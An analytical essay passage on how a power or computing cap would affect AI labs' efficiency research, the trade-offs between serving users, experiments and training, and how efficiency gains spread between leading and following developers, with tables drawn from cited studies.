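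Even that would need careful interpretation, because labs have strong reasons to save computing even when electricity isn't scarce. If electricity made up 7% of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026, as in Epoch AI's model, it cost about $630 million. Cutting operations by 10% across all of Anthropic's work could have saved about $890 million in those six months, but only about $63 million of that would have been electricity.

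## Computing power as an input to efficiency research

Labs need computing power to find more efficient ways to train or run their models. Researchers test a change by training models with and without it and comparing the results, as DeepSeek did with 8-bit arithmetic. If an electricity shortage limited a lab's computing power, efficiency gains would become more valuable, but the lab would have less computing power for the experiments needed to find them. This is the main objection to the idea that scarcity would speed up efficiency research.

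### How developers divide their computing

Most of the computing that developers use for research and development (R&D) doesn't go into training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, but only 9.6% of it on final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D computing spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

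OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between R&D and inference. OpenAI could expand both because its computing fleet grew from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW that year.

When computing is capped, one use can grow only if another shrinks. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing and divides them roughly as OpenAI did in 2025, with final training runs still taking a tenth of R&D computing. Its users want 20% more answers, and the lab wants to double its final training run.

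| | Serving users | Experiments and other research | Final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 20% more answers | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| 20% more answers and a doubled final run | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| The same, after a 20% cut in operations per answer | 48 | 42 | 10 |

If the lab meets both demands, it loses a third of its research computing. Using 20% fewer operations per answer would restore most of that, but the lab may need the experiments it gave up to work out how to do so.

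A lab can, to some extent, trade computing power between training and serving. For instance, it can train a small model for longer so that it does the work of a larger one while needing less computing power to run. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* suggests that labs should devote similar amounts to both if they can make such trades freely.

### What an experiment costs under a cap

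In the earlier illustrative calculation, the power and chips for one unit of output cost 11, and under the cap that unit earned 22. A lab that uses the same computing for an experiment gives up the 22. The cap therefore raises the cost of experiments as well as the value of what they find:

| | Without a cap | Under the cap | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of a 20% cut in operations, per unit of output | 2.2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
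| Cost of one unit of computing for experiments | 11 | 22 | 2 |
| Cost of a researcher | Unchanged | Unchanged | 1 |

For each unit of output that benefits, the return on a researcher's salary rises 2.5-fold, but the return on experimental computing rises by only a quarter. A tighter cap wouldn't raise the return on experimental computing further. If output earned 44 a unit, the saving would be worth 11 and the experiment would cost 44, the same ratio as before.

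A lab with a capped electricity supply would have good reason to favour research that needs a lot of thought but little computing power, such as reanalysing old training runs or learning to predict a large model's behaviour from small ones. How much of the lab's usual research this could replace depends on how many useful discoveries people can make without large experiments.

### What past discoveries needed

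Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Barnett estimated how many operations the experiments in each innovation's original paper took and how fast the hardware was, then calculated how many of the innovations would have fitted under a cap on total operations and how many under a cap on hardware speed.

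Very strict caps on computing power would still have allowed about half of the algorithmic innovations Barnett studied, whether the cap was the number of operations used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or the speed of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The experiments behind the transformer, the basic design of most current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight GPUs. Those behind DeepSeek's latent attention took about 1.6 × 10^23, roughly 4,000 times as many but only about 4% of the main training run for DeepSeek's V3 model.

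Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations. Most of the nine do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check that a model's quality holds up without training a whole model. Some need many chips for a short time. One method for spreading training across GPUs used the equivalent of about 480 H100s. A power cap also limits how many chips can run at once, but a frontier developer could easily fit in a test of that size. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

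However, Barnett's figures come from papers about successful ideas. They leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests of whether an idea still helps in larger models. They also exclude unpublished methods from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

A rough comparison suggests how much might be missing. Among innovations that need a significant number of operations, Barnett expects the median to need about 10^24 operations in 2028 if past trends continue. At the speed DeepSeek measured on its H800s and a rental price of $2 an hour per GPU, that would cost about $1.4 million. OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D computing, excluding final training runs, would pay for about 3,000 such projects. OpenAI presumably made far fewer than 3,000 important discoveries that year, so much of the money must have gone on failures, large-scale tests and other work.

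The operations behind each innovation have also been growing 2.5-fold a year. With a constant power supply and chips that improve by 40% a year, the number of typical projects that a megawatt could support would fall by about 45% a year. But researchers may be running larger experiments partly because they have the computing power to do so. Barnett expects that under scarcity they would run smaller ones and abandon unpromising ideas sooner. The study can't test this, because the leading labs had plenty of computing power in the period it covers.

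### Whether researchers can replace computing

If researchers and computing are easy to substitute for each other, a lab with capped computing could hire more people to choose and design its experiments better. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of their model gives 2.58, which means easy substitution, while the other gives -0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labs need researchers and experiments in fixed proportion.

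The versions disagree because they measure computing in different units. The one that gives 2.58 counts operations. The one that gives -0.10 counts experiments close to the size of the largest models:

```
near-frontier experiments = x × (research computing / frontier training computing)
```

Here x is larger when small experiments predict the behaviour of large models well.

An invented example shows how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose that over several years the price of computing falls by 90% and researchers' wages double. A lab's staff grows tenfold, while its computing for research and for frontier training each grow 1,000-fold. A near-frontier experiment then takes 1,000 times as many operations at a tenth of the price per operation, so it costs 100 times as much.

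| Unit of computing | Price relative to a researcher | Quantity per researcher | Implied elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | One-twentieth as high | 100 times as many | 1.5 |
| Near-frontier experiments | 50 times as high | One-tenth as many | 0.6 |

The same history makes substitution look easy in operations and hard in experiments.

Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates deserves much weight. They had no annual data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, but the -0.10 estimate depends on how that number changed. The 2.58 estimate is also fragile, because it falls below one, to 0.89, when they calculate computing prices differently.

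The uncertainty matters a great deal for a capped lab. Suppose the cap halves its research computing, and that researchers and computing were equally important to begin with. Its total research effort would change as follows:

| Elasticity | Same number of researchers | Twice as many researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 | -27% | +15% |
| 0.89 | -30% | -3% |
| 0 | -50% | -50% |

With an elasticity of zero, hiring doesn't help. But if progress depends on near-frontier experiments, a cap may do less harm than the table suggests, because it also limits the size of the lab's frontier models. A lab that keeps the same balance between research and training can run as many near-frontier experiments as before. The lab falls behind if it moves research computing to serving users, or if rivals outside the cap train larger models that it has to match.

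### AI systems as efficiency researchers

A capped lab may be able to get more research labour from AI models, without hiring. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new Claude model receives code that trains a small AI model, and tries to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

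Anthropic was testing its own models, and the task suits them because it has a fixed goal and each attempt is easy to time. Engineers have presumably already found many of the easy improvements in the code that trains the company's main models, so a 52-fold gain there is very unlikely.

In *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), OpenAI reports smaller gains in the system that serves its users. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote low-level GPU programs, which helped cut serving costs by 20%. The model also ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model it uses for speculative decoding, and made token generation over 15% more efficient. These figures are also self-reported. OpenAI describes a "compute-constrained world" in which demand grows faster than capacity, so scarce computing power was at least part of its motive, though it doesn't single out electricity.

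AI systems that do research also need computing power to run. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research computing used to run internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. It doesn't give the starting or ending figures, so the share could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. It also cautions that this growth doesn't measure research progress.

In another Anthropic experiment, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. If computing under a cap could earn twice its cost, as in the illustrative calculation, each hour would cost the lab $45 in lost sales. That is still cheap compared with a human researcher, so a cap probably wouldn't stop labs from using AI researchers. The agents did much better than two human researchers had done in about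 a week, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A lab would still need larger experiments to find out whether a result holds at that scale.

AI agents doing research may also run out of ideas sooner than people do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by the research organisation METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly.

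Whether plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce computing depends on what limits the research. If good ideas and careful analysis are scarce, AI researchers help a lot, and labs can run more of them on the same electricity as models need less computing to run. If experiments are the limit, additional AI researchers will mostly wait for chips to become available. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that a leading lab in 2027 will use 5–10% of its computing to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. With that split, cutting the computing needed to run the AI researchers to zero would free at most a tenth of the lab's total.

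A newer economics paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models how AI labour could replace human labour in AI research but leaves shortages of computing power for experiments to future work. Anthropic writes that a sudden loss of computing or electricity would slow AI progress.

### When a cap would speed up research

A cap can speed up efficiency research only if the lab moves enough people and computing into it to make up for having less computing overall. A simple model shows how much it would have to move:

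```
research effort = staff^(1/3) × computing^(2/3)
```

The weights come from an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. The formula implies an elasticity of one, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Suppose that efficiency research starts with 20% of the lab's researchers and research computing, and that the lab's power would have doubled every year without the cap. If the cap doesn't affect staff numbers, the lab needs the following share to match the pace it would have had:

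| Years under the cap | Computing relative to no cap | Share of research needed for the same pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 32% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 50% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 80% |
| 4 | 1/16 | More than 100% |

If the lab immediately raised efficiency research's share to 40%, that research would be faster than without a cap after one year but slower after two. It would match the pace without a cap if the share rose exactly as in the table, which is possible for only about three years.

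The result depends heavily on how much research the lab can redirect. If half of its research already counts as efficiency work, that share needs to rise to 79% after one year and more than 100% after two. This case may be more realistic, because much ordinary research on training methods also reduces the operations needed for a given result. The other research would slow down in any case, since it would have less computing power and fewer people.

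The model may be too pessimistic about the early years. A lab would normally cancel its least promising experiments first, and some of those would have duplicated other teams' work. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that a long shortage could lead researchers to develop algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Researchers might then miss gains that appear only at large scale, however.

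But the model assumes that research keeps its share of the lab's computing power. If the lab prioritizes paying customers, efficiency research could slow down from the start.

Over a longer period, the lab would need far more research labour to keep up. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing threefold a year. If staff kept growing at that rate but computing grew only 1.4-fold a year, from better chips alone, research effort would grow about 1.8-fold a year. Algorithmic progress would eventually slow to the same rate, if its relationship to effort held. To maintain the old pace, research labour would have to grow about 14-fold every year. No lab could hire people that fast. The number of AI systems doing research could grow that fast only if each one needed much less computing every year or if the lab kept taking computing away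 from their experiments.

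## Which efficiency gains other developers can copy

If a power cap led a lab to find more efficient methods, its rivals might soon use them too. Another lab can adopt a published model design within months, while a more efficient data center helps only the company that runs it. A cap's effect on competition therefore depends on which kind of efficiency gain it produces.

### What a copier needs

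| Kind of gain | Example | What a copier needs | How long copying has taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published model design | DeepSeek's latent attention | The paper, engineers and a new training run | Months |
| Unpublished training method | The training behind OpenAI's first reasoning models | Researchers who can rediscover it, or someone who has worked on it | Four months to over a year |
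| Code tied to one chip | DeepSeek's communication code for the H800 | The same chip, or engineers who can rewrite the code | Not measured |
| Chips on sale | The AMD GPU in Frontier | Money and permission to buy | As long as delivery takes |
| Engineering tied to one site | Google's cooling and power conversion | Capital, and often a new building | Many years |

Code written for one chip rarely works well on another, but the idea behind it may still be useful there. Reserving processor units for moving data, as DeepSeek did on the H800, makes little sense on a chip with dedicated communication hardware. DeepSeek's later method of computing and communicating at the same time runs on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips, so a skilled team can adapt such methods to other chips. This should take less work as AI models become better at rewriting GPU programs.

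A company that buys a chip benefits from the designer's research without needing researchers of its own. But it must have the money and, where export controls apply, permission. Chinese buyers who can't get permission may have to use less efficient systems, such as Huawei's CloudMatrix.

Some companies, such as Google, Meta and Amazon, design chips mainly for themselves (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). Outsiders can rent some of these chips through cloud services, but the companies' own teams probably pay less and get them earlier.

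Efficiency gains tied to a data center site spread slowly even when everyone knows how to achieve them. Other operators can read how Google keeps its cooling and power conversion losses so low, but they may have to refit or replace a building to do the same.

### DeepSeek's designs in other models

DeepSeek publishes its designs and its models' weights, the parameters that a model learns in training, so other developers can copy a design or run the finished model. Kimi K2, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in July 2025, uses latent attention and closely follows the layout of DeepSeek-V3, released less than seven months earlier. Z.ai's GLM-5, released in February 2026, uses the sparse attention that DeepSeek introduced in September 2025.

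Labs don't always adopt a published design. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, for example, came out after DeepSeek had described latent attention but didn't use it.

Jin and colleagues measured uptake of several families of open models by counting forks, which are copies of a code repository that a developer can modify. Chinese and American developers forked the repositories at similar rates just after release. Forking then kept growing in China but levelled off earlier in the United States. The figures are rough, because the study infers a developer's country from the time of day. A fork is also better evidence that someone wanted to use a model than that they built its design into a new one.

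Commercial copying is harder to trace. Researchers at American companies mention Chinese open models in their papers, but US patents almost never do. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal review and political caution keep the names out of patents. If so, patent counts would understate how much American firms have borrowed.

Scarcity seems to explain little of this spread. DeepSeek's workarounds for the H800's slow links are the least useful to a lab with faster links, while latent and sparse attention help on any chip.

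Scarcity also does not force a lab to publish. OpenAI says it is short of computing power too, but it reveals little about how it trains its models. Meta, by contrast, had plenty of chips when it released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023. If DeepSeek had kept its designs secret, its chip shortage would have been just as severe, but other labs would have had to work out the designs themselves.

The export controls may still have made openness more attractive in China. Jin and colleagues argue that open models are worth more to developers who fear losing access to foreign ones. Around four major US policy events, weekly forks of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository in the hours they assign to China, compared with 0.012 in the hours they assign to the United States. But Chinese government strategies had encouraged open collaboration since 2015, well before the chip controls,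 so the controls can at most have strengthened an existing policy.

### Methods that labs keep secret

OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues write that advances at frontier developers now spread through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change companies.

Secrecy has delayed rivals by months rather than many years. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks. OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open model of this kind, though R1 didn't fully catch up.

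The delay may have been shorter partly because o1-preview showed the approach was worth trying. Researchers who know that a method exists can stop spending time on alternatives, even if nobody tells them how it works.

These delays measure how long rivals took to get similar results, so they don't prove that anyone copied OpenAI's methods. DeepSeek could have found a different way to train a reasoning model. Capabilities can also spread when a developer trains a model on another model's outputs.

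### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues explain why cheaper AI doesn't necessarily help small developers catch up. In their model, a developer's investment buys operations, and the operations produce performance:

```
performance = f_algorithms( f_hardware( investment ) )
```

Better chips and better methods each have two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance.

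The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

Suppose a model can find serious software flaws once its performance passes some threshold. A developer that spends $1 billion on training might reach the threshold this year, one that spends $100 million might reach it next year, and a university group might reach it a few years later. By then, the largest developer has a much better model, because the efficiency improvements that helped the university group reach the threshold also let the largest developer get more performance from its $1 billion.

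Large developers have also increased their spending faster than others, which widens the gap. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Pilz and colleagues expect this trend to continue for at least a while.

The gap matters less for tasks where better performance eventually stops being useful. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a larger budget now gives a developer almost no advantage on that task. In contests such as financial trading, a developer with a slightly better model can take most of the reward, and the largest spender may stay ahead even with a small advantage.

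Under a power cap, a developer's limit is in megawatts instead of dollars, so cheaper chips alone don't improve its models.

### A leader and a follower

A leader has ten times as much power for training as a follower. Each developer's training capacity is

```
training capacity = power x operations per joule x algorithmic efficiency
```

Without a cap, both developers double their power every year. They buy chips that perform 40% more operations per joule each year, and each improves its algorithmic efficiency threefold a year through its own research, without copying anything from the other.

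The follower's delay in the table is how long it would need to reach the training capacity that the leader has on that date.

| | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Follower's delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start, without a cap | 100 | 10 | 10 | 13 months |
| After two years, both growing | 7,060 | 706 | 10 | 13 months |
| After two years, only the leader capped | 1,760 | 706 | 2.5 | 5 months |
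| After two years, both capped | 1,760 | 176 | 10 | 19 months |

If both keep growing at the same rate, the follower improves greatly but the ratio between them stays at 10. If the follower's power grew by only 50% a year while the leader's doubled, the ratio would rise to about 18 in two years.

If a cap applied only to the leader, the follower would overtake it after about 3.3 years, even without copying anything. To keep its tenfold advantage, the leader would have to improve its algorithms sixfold a year instead of threefold, with less computing for experiments than it would have had without the cap.

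Copying would undo much of that effort. If the leader managed a sixfold improvement every year and the follower copied the additional gains a year later, the ratio would stay at 10 for the first year and then halve every year, as it would have from the start without the extra research. Keeping a method secret for a year would therefore delay the follower's catching up by about a year.

When both developers' power is capped, the ratio stays at 10 but the follower's delay rises from 13 months to 19, because the follower can no longer add power and has to close the gap with better chips and algorithms alone. A cap on everyone could therefore protect the leader.

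The example assumes the follower can get power and chips that the leader can't. This is plausible if the leader's sites are all in one region with a crowded grid, but much less so if the shortage is worldwide. It also assumes the cap doesn't slow the leader's algorithmic research. If it does, the gap would narrow faster when only the leader is capped.

### Gains that grow with scale

In the example, a better method helps the leader and the follower equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that many past gains helped large developers more than small ones.

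An earlier study estimated that between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic progress cut the operations needed to train a language model of a given performance by a factor of 22,000. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular improvements, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer. Together, the improvements cut the operations needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separately measured gains gives 21.7, so some of them overlapped. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the small-scale total to about 76, still far short of 22,000.

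The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. To reach a fairly poor level of performance, the transformer needed 7.9 times fewer operations than the LSTM. To reach a better level, it needed 29 times fewer. They extended these trends to the 1.3 × 10^22 operations they use for a large model in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Estimated saving at 2023 scale |
| --- | --- |
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
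| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,400-fold |

The first two gains grow with scale and account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have benefited much more from algorithmic progress than small ones, and that energy shortages could slow that progress. Small developers may also miss some methods that look unimpressive in small experiments.

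The evidence for the exact size of these gains is fairly weak. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek-V3, so the 2023 figures rely on a very long extrapolation. Few researchers have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, which might perform better with different settings. But the two scale-dependent gains would still account for most of the total if the difference in scaling were 25% larger or smaller than estimated.

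Even if the figures are right, they matter less for a serious competitor than for a university group. The paper estimates that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% for every 4.1-fold increase in training operations, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing would gain a little under half as much from the switch. That would widen the gap between their models, but the follower would still need ten times as much computing to match the leader's, just as it did before both switched.

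Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how strong the effect could be in an extreme case:

```
capability = min(algorithmic efficiency, training operations) x training operations
```

Suppose a small developer has 10 units of training operations and an algorithmic efficiency of 10, so its capability, the product of the two, is 100. If it copies a method that could raise algorithmic efficiency to 50, its capability stays at 100, because it doesn't have enough operations to use the method. With the same method, a developer with 50 units of training operations would increase its capability from 500 to 2,500.

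They also suggest that labs may have favoured methods that work at large scale because their computing kept growing. If a long shortage turned research toward smaller training runs, smaller developers could use more of the leader's discoveries, unless the leader kept them secret.

Small developers can clearly already use some efficiency gains. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic improvements cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's performance in predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year, at a scale many small developers can afford. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 76-fold gain, which covers different years and a different starting point, but it is strong evidence that small-scale training has become more efficient.

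### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI compares models with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The same data include estimates of the operations used in training, which allow a rough comparison of how quickly developers with less computing have caught up:

| Model | Released | Training operations | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
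| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

DeepSeek gained 13 points on the index in a year with only 27% more training operations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index normally rises by about 4.5 points when training operations double, so a 13-point gain would take about eight times as many operations. After allowing for the additional 27%, DeepSeek's methods seem to have become about six times as efficient, twice the threefold annual improvement that Cunningham and colleagues assume for the field.

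DeepSeek is probably the closest case to a frontier developer with a fixed training budget. But its later models reason at greater length, so they use more electricity per answer. DeepSeek could also learn from what other labs had already tried. A leading lab under an electricity cap would have fewer examples to follow and shouldn't expect to improve as quickly.

Epoch AI finds that between January and May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, or 8 points on the index. The average was three months in an earlier estimate covering January 2023 to October 2025. Many open models come from developers with much less computing power than the leaders, so a gap of a few months suggests that efficiency gains spread quickly.

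The four-month figure favors open models because it counts an open model as caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher than the closed one, the delay is six months. Epoch AI also compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers concentrate on public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports open models trailing by 6–7 months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and by about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly. Some labs don't release their best models, so the frontier may be further ahead than public comparisons show.

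An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still perform much worse than the best one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) finds that in June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model scored 60.

An open model may be good enough for many customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's business, but that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. Hardware requirements have also fallen. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer GPUs matched frontier performance within a year.

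A gap of several months that neither closes nor grows very large roughly fits Pilz and colleagues' model. Efficiency gains let more developers reach last year's capabilities, while the largest spenders use the same gains to build something better. The open models' progress on much smaller training budgets is harder to reconcile with a large and permanent advantage from scale.

### Old chips under a power cap

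A cap would make differences in hardware matter more. Suppose two labs have the same algorithms and 100 MW each, but one has chips that are three years older. If the energy efficiency of chips improves by 40% a year, the lab with the newer chips can perform about 2.7 times as many operations with the same electricity.

Without a cap on electricity, the second lab could run more chips, as Huawei did. Under a cap, it would have to replace its old chips, so it would need capital even though it had no shortage of computers.

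Some copied methods also need newer chips. A lab whose chips can't do fast 8-bit arithmetic gets little of the speed DeepSeek gained from it. But a method that halves the operations per answer saves about half the electricity on old or new chips. A poorer lab therefore has the best chance of keeping up by using algorithmic improvements, provided that someone publishes them or its researchers can rediscover them.

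If the cap applied only to the leader, a follower with access to electricity could keep using its older chips. A shortage that affected everyone would most help the owners of the newest hardware.

### The incentive to keep methods secret

A lab has less reason to pay for research that its rivals will soon use. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a method that cuts operations by 20% could be worth half as much to a capped lab if rivals adopted it too, because their output would also rise.

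Suppose the method stays useful for two years, and that its value halves when rivals copy it:

| When rivals copy the method | Value to the lab that found it |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 100% |
| After a year | 75% |
| After four months | 58% |
| Immediately, because the lab publishes it | 50% |

A project that cost 70% of the full value would be worth doing if the lab expected to keep the result secret for a year, but not if it expected rivals to have it in four months. Scarcity would still raise the value of the research in every row, so a lab could do more efficiency research and publish less of it.

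A lab might lose less from having its discovery copied during a severe shortage. If every lab has more customers than it can serve, a rival's extra output doesn't take customers from the lab that made the discovery, and prices may barely fall. But the rival could use the method to train a better model, which would matter more once the shortage ended.

Some developers have reasons to publish anyway. Jin and colleagues find that when outside developers adapt open models, the best versions repeatedly match or beat the original releases on benchmarks, so a developer that shares its model can get useful work from others. A follower also loses less by publishing if the leaders already know most of its methods.

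Companies that sell chips face a different incentive because they earn money from their improvements by selling them. NVIDIA has good reason to put a more efficient design into as many data centres as it can. A company that designs chips for its own use might prefer to keep its improvements to itself. A cap on all developers could therefore spread hardware gains through ordinary sales while making algorithmic gains more secret, though poorer labs would still have to find the money for new chips.

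Secrecy would also waste scarce electricity. By Barnett's estimate, the experiments behind latent attention used about 4% as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's main training run. If five capped labs each had to repeat those experiments, together they would use about 20% as many operations as that run, before counting failed attempts. An agreement that capped every lab could avoid some of this waste by requiring labs to share their methods, but each lab would then have less reason to fund research into new ones.
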